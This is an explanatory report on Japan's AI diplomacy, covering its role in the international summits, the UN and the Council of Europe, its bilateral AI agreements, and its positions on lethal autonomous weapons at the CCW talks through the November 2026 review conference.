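Japan has taken part in all four international AI summits: Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. The most practical result for Japan came from Seoul, where it agreed with nine other countries and the EU to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The G7 statement of October 2026 and the Paris Call, a French-led declaration the following month, both cite the resulting network as a way to improve model evaluation.

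At the United Nations, Japan works with China as well as against it. Both were among the 123 co-sponsors of the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024, and they co-sponsored another that July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all UN members can join. The dialogue is therefore closer than the Friends Group to what Taira asked for, but Japan has less control over its agenda.

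The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan helped negotiate the convention as an observer and signed it in February 2025, but would have to ratify it to be bound by its terms. The MOFA page on AI diplomacy mentions the one-week study visit of March 2026 but not the convention, which suggests that ratification is not a priority.

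In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, whose 2022 summit Japan hosted, merged its work with the OECD's. According to ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), the partnership now brings together the OECD's members and its own. Japan supports the partnership through an expert centre in Tokyo, which organised the workshop. The centre's head, Yuko Harayama, summed up the discussions at the first meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and moderated some of those at the second.

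### Bilateral agreements

Japan's agreements with its oldest partners vary in how much they concern safety. In October 2025, a week after Sanae Takaichi became prime minister, Japan and the United States signed a technology agreement that covers AI exports, policies that favour innovation, and cooperation between their AI safety bodies. Britain works with Japan on policy advice in Southeast Asia, as in the Thai workshop. Japan and the EU have had a digital partnership since 2022, under which ministers discuss AI among other subjects.

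Most of the new activity in 2026 was with other countries:

- France: a joint statement in April set out cooperation on AI safety, AI for security and training in third countries. It led to the high-level dialogue that MOFA chaired for Japan in June. On 5 November, officials also discussed AI security at separate talks on communications policy, the first in almost two years, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026) ("Japan-France ICT policy talks in Tokyo after 23 months").
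- India: the two governments launched an AI cooperation initiative in August 2025 and held their first strategic dialogue in Mumbai and Bengaluru the following April. The initiative is mostly about joint innovation and making both countries more competitive.
- South Korea: officials met in Tokyo in February and in Seoul on 21 October. The first meeting was between diplomats, and the second added the ministries for technology, industry and education.

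The Korean talks show that such meetings can make progress, but slowly. The two sides discussed frontier AI, the Hiroshima AI Process and work in developing countries, and agreed to keep meeting. But MOFA's announcement mentions no joint project, as Akinai points out in *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催* (2026) ("Japan and South Korea hold second AI talks in Seoul"). The two countries' safety institutes had got further. Thirty of their researchers and engineers held a first joint workshop on 8 and 9 October, which covered subjects such as testing models in different languages and cultures.

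### Three prime ministers

The process has kept its structure through two changes of prime minister. Kishida's government negotiated the texts and launched the Friends Group. Under Shigeru Ishiba, who took office in October 2024, the reporting framework opened and Japan launched the Partners' Community. In February 2025, a MOFA vice-minister said the process was moving from forming global governance to implementing it, according to MOFA's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025).

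Takaichi, who succeeded Ishiba in October 2025, has kept all of this but linked it more closely to economic growth. According to MOFA, its representative at the Friends Group's March 2026 meeting called AI a pillar of Japan's growth strategy and promised to promote public and private investment. This is a change of emphasis, since Ishiba's government had already begun the partnership with India and passed the AI Promotion Act.

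In the autumn of 2026 Takaichi began to talk more about the dangers of AI. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Takaichi told them that the most advanced AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to deal with these challenges together. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) adds that Takaichi wants Japan to host an AI summit soon.

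Japan did not sign the meeting's declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* ("Japan's prime minister calls for more AI safety but does not agree to international rules"), contrasted this with the speech. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer.

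Japan's failure to sign is awkward because the official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names the Hiroshima process first among the efforts it builds on. One possible reason is that signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation, while Japan's own AI law contains no penalties. Another is that Japan preferred to stay close to the United States, which took part in the meeting but did not sign either. France and Canada were the only G7 countries to sign.

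Signing the Paris Call would probably have changed little in practice. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call sets no common limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. The declaration remained open to new signatories, so Japan could still join.

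## What rules does Japan want for autonomous weapons?

Japan wants governments to rule out weapons that kill with no human involvement, and to limit what other autonomous weapons can attack, where and for how long. As with civilian AI, it does not insist that the rules be legally binding. It also wants the major military powers to agree to the rules, which in practice lets Russia or the United States block them. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva ordered two more years of work on a text and left open whether the text will be legally binding.

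### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW's 128 parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. One precedent for restricting LAWS is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons").

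Since 2017 the parties have discussed LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) made up of government delegations. In 2023 they told it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). The GGE had until 2026 to finish, when the parties would hold their next review conference. The parties and the GGE both work by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision.

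### What Japan proposed in 2024

MOFA sets out Japan's position most fully in its *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024), which it sent after the General Assembly asked governments for their views. Japan identifies lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by their ability to choose and attack targets on their own, and did not want discussions to wait for a formal definition. It argued that autonomy is a matter of degree and that the technology keeps changing, so governments should discuss what a weapon does and whether its use can be lawful.

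Japan would forbid two classes of weapon:

- weapons that nobody can use in line with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering
- lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, with no appropriate level of human judgment and outside a responsible chain of command

The first prohibition adds little, because such weapons are already illegal. The second goes further, since Japan notes that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human involvement. Japan argues that the law requires human involvement in practice, because its duties fall on the parties to a conflict and not on machines, and because it may be impossible to find the person responsible for an attack if nobody took part in it.

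All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions. Japan wants to limit the types of target they can attack and the duration, area and scale of their operations, using mechanisms such as self-destruction and self-deactivation. These limits should help commanders distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Commanders and operators would need enough information about a weapon to use it as they intend. Japan also wants testing, training, safeguards against unintended attacks and monitoring of systems that keep learning after deployment. It proposes no figures for the limits, and each country would decide how to review its own weapons.

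In its paper, Japan asks for "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It mainly uses "effective" to mean universal. The rules must include the countries with the most advanced technology, and Japan thinks only consensus can achieve this. It suggests making progress through codes of conduct, guidelines and political declarations. The paper does not explain how such documents would restrain a government that agreed to them but later wanted to ignore them. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, urges governments to be as transparent as possible about the different policy options, and Japan could be clearer about how non-binding rules would work.

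### Two hypothetical weapons

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks. It can search only a five-kilometre square that troops have checked for civilians, it attacks only armoured vehicles, and it shuts itself down after 30 minutes. Once launched, it picks its own target, so it fits Japan's description of an autonomous weapon. Japan would probably still allow it, because a commander who understands the drone has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, and can be held responsible for the result. The drone would also have to distinguish reliably between tanks and civilian vehicles such as buses.

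Suppose software launches armed drones across a whole region, with no time limit, whenever its sensors detect what it classes as an enemy. No officer decides on an attack or knows enough to stop one. Japan would forbid this weapon under its second prohibition, even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

Cases in between are harder to judge. If the commander sent the tank-hunting drone over an entire province for a week, a human would have been involved, but only slightly. In its paper, Japan calls for limits on area and duration but sets no maximum for either, and it accepts that "meaningful" involvement may vary from weapon to weapon. Two governments could therefore agree to Japan's rules and still disagree about whether they allow this use of the drone.

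### The 2023 draft articles

Much of the detail of Japan's position comes from draft articles it submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poland joined them in May. As Japan's 2024 paper describes them, Article 1 contains measures to prevent the development and use of weapons that can never comply with humanitarian law. Articles 2 to 5 contain measures for other autonomous weapons, following the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Article 6 deals with accountability.

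The draft articles are set out like a treaty, but their sponsors submitted them as a working paper, and their prohibitions are based on existing law. Supporters of a treaty want new prohibitions. Human Rights Watch (2022), for example, proposed banning autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, banning those that target people, and regulating the rest. A weapon that could reliably attack only enemy soldiers might satisfy the draft articles, because soldiers are usually lawful targets, but the Human Rights Watch proposal would ban it.

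### What has changed since 2019

In MOFA's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), Japan wanted rules only for fully autonomous lethal weapons without "meaningful human control". It said that governments should not restrict the highly automated weapons already in service, and that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not yet exist. By 2024, Japan had accepted restrictions on autonomous weapons in general.

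However, Japan's language on human control has become looser. The 2019 paper calls meaningful human control indispensable. The 2024 paper mostly refers to "human involvement" and "appropriate" human judgment, and explains that governments disagree about the terms. The looser wording may help governments agree, but it makes the standard harder to apply.

Japan's argument about a treaty has also changed. In 2019 it called rules on fully autonomous weapons "intrinsically desirable" but said an effective binding instrument was too difficult to draft immediately because governments disagreed about basic definitions. Japan was also cautious because AI has both civilian and military uses and because Japan saw strategic value in "semi-autonomous" defences, according to The Diplomat (2019). The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan was among the countries that blocked moves towards binding rules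 at the 2021 review conference. By 2024 its objection was no longer mainly about timing, since it said the outcome did not need to be binding.

### Japan's votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, so supporters of a treaty now use its votes to show how many countries agree with them. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft before the full Assembly does.

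| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly | Japan's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 for | Not confirmed |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Not confirmed |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Not against; otherwise not confirmed |

Japan voted for the UN General Assembly resolution in 2023, according to a January 2025 summary by its disarmament delegation in Geneva, which lists the G7 among those in favour. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* does not name Japan among the opponents or abstainers in that year's committee vote. The 2024 totals come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign group, and from a United Nations press release. The 2025 totals come from Stop Killer Robots and the official record,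 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The drafts have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked for a report, and in 2024 it arranged talks in New York that all countries could join. The draft of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiating an instrument. Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus as the five opponents, so Japan did not vote against the draft. But the newspaper names only China among the nine abstainers and does not report how Japan voted. Japan probably voted in favour, since most countries did and it had supported the first resolution.

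Like the rest of the G7, the United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but it has since moved into opposition. This makes Japan's position more awkward, because Japan wants rules that its main ally will accept.

Japan prefers to work through the CCW rather than the Assembly. Its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament told the First Committee in October 2025 that the CCW's GGE "remains the most appropriate venue" (Ichikawa, 2025). In a working paper the next month, Japan again called for effective rules under the CCW and for a balance between security and humanitarian concerns (Japan, 2025).

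### Why military AI is a separate subject

Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan supplies and recommend decisions. Japan wants governments to discuss these uses outside the LAWS talks. In MOFA's *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Japan strongly supports the US-led Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which is not legally binding, and the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It wants more countries to join both.

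Japan justified the separation in 2024 by arguing that armed forces already use AI lawfully in existing weapons and decision-support tools, and that prohibitions designed for LAWS would not suit these uses. It also fears that rules aimed at a particular technology would discourage civilian research. Ichikawa again argued for flexibility at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, calling for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to military AI.

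The 2025 paper names bias, misuse, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict as dangers of military AI. It also welcomes the promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and calls on the other nuclear powers to do the same.

The separation is reasonable for organising negotiations, since a ban suited to weapons may not suit supply software. But some systems fall near the boundary. If AI selects a target and an officer approves it within seconds, the weapon is not fully autonomous, though the officer may have very little influence on the decision. Under Japan's approach, voluntary principles would govern most of what happens before the officer's approval.

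### The 2026 talks

Support for negotiations grew before the GGE's final session. By 4 September, 76 countries, including a majority of CCW parties (70), had backed negotiations based on the GGE's draft text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Japan spoke at least five times at the March session.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises it, is close to what Japan proposed in 2024. It describes LAWS in similar terms, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses its specific target and timing. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale. People should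 be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

The GGE did not agree on specific new prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, complained that the report mostly restated general principles. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour is unpredictable. The second ban had wide support but was not in the final text, although Japan's paper had stressed predictability.

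In a statement on 7 September, Ichikawa (2026) praised the report as a "remarkable outcome" and called for norms that are "both universal and effective". In the same statement, Japan asked the review conference to let the GGE build on its work within the CCW, where the major powers are present, but did not ask for treaty negotiations or mention whether the rules should be binding.

The review conference opened on 16 November with several rival plans. The United States wanted a non-binding document because governments could revise it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification, and it wanted a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Another proposal would have allowed until 2028 to negotiate one. By the middle of the week, 98 countries supported a binding instrument, according to Stop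 Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The closed-door bargaining ended early on 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still included an instruction for governments to "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

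According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the final document, the GGE must now draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and report in 2028. Previously, it had only to draft elements of an instrument. The text must explain how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how governments should implement it. The GGE will also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

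The document also records that the parties at the conference could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, or formally review how the convention was working. Japan attended, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun could not confirm from published documents anything Japan said there. Talks nevertheless continue in the GGE, by consensus and on the basis of the group's report, as Japan had requested in September.

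Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

### Does defence policy match the diplomacy?

In its Defense AI Vision, published in November 2026, Japan's defence ministry repeats the diplomats' position that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The first of the document's five principles is that humans hold judgment and responsibility, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) ("Defence ministry's new AI guidelines put human judgment and responsibility first") reports. The second requires compliance with international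 law, including humanitarian law.

The Vision builds on a July 2024 policy that named seven fields for AI, including detecting and identifying targets, command and control, and unmanned equipment. The ministry now wants AI to change how the armed forces operate, partly because a shrinking population leaves them with fewer people. Japan's 2019 and 2024 papers also mentioned saving labour as an advantage of autonomous weapons under human control.

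The most important change is that the ministry wants people to set an AI system's purpose and authority, monitor it according to the risk, and intervene when necessary, rather than only check its output. Staff are to receive training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In command and control, AI is supposed to organise information and narrow the options, leaving the decision to a person.

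All of this is compatible with Japan's position in Geneva. That position permits considerable autonomy, because a person who supervises a system may be much less involved in each of its actions than one who approves them. The Vision does not specify which missions need human intervention or at what stage. The ministry intends to settle these details in a later implementation plan.

### Criticism and Japan's replies

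Japan's pledge covers only weapons with no human involvement. A government could keep it while using weapons that choose their own human targets after an officer switches them on. Campaigners therefore prefer the standard of meaningful human control, which Japan used in 2019. Japan replied in its 2024 paper that the remaining weapons would face restrictions, and that autonomous functions under human command can reduce mistakes and improve compliance with the law. That is a fair answer if the restrictions are strict, but Japan has not proposed how strict they should be.

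In July 2026, Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation with its roots in Japan, called for a complete ban on systems designed to select and attack people, according to Toda Peace Institute's *SGI Issues Statement on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The group bases its argument on human dignity, so making the weapons more accurate would not answer its objection. Japan's 2024 paper does not propose such a ban. Its position is, in effect, that governments should judge a weapon by whether people can use it lawfully and take responsibility for it. The paper mentions human dignity in general terms but does not address whether a machine should ever choose a person to kill.

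Other critics object to the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that this rule, together with the lack of deadlines and of a common purpose, made a treaty unlikely under the CCW. The November conference is evidence for this view. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention as a way around the rule. If a majority of the parties, now at least 65, agree to a written proposal, they can convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. The 70 parties that backed negotiations would be enough if they all supported this route, but some may not.

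Japan replies that rules without the major powers would not be effective. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the security argument that a treaty China, Russia and North Korea refused to join would restrict Japan but not these neighbours. This is the strongest argument for Japan's position, but Japan's own record weakens it. Japan belongs to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, although China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Human Rights Watch (2019) cited Japan's support for both as proof that the country knew the value of an "independent and principled position".

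Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the Diet's upper house, raised similar criticism on 1 December 2026, when he told its foreign affairs and defence committee that Japan should lead the way to legally binding rules on LAWS. He also asked who would be responsible if AI led the armed forces to give a wrong order or take a wrong action. A defence ministry official replied that the ministry would continue to study the question, according to Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper. Its report contains no reply from MOFA on binding rules. The defence ministry's answer is a problem for Japan's diplomats, who have told the UN that responsibility for using a weapon must always be clear.
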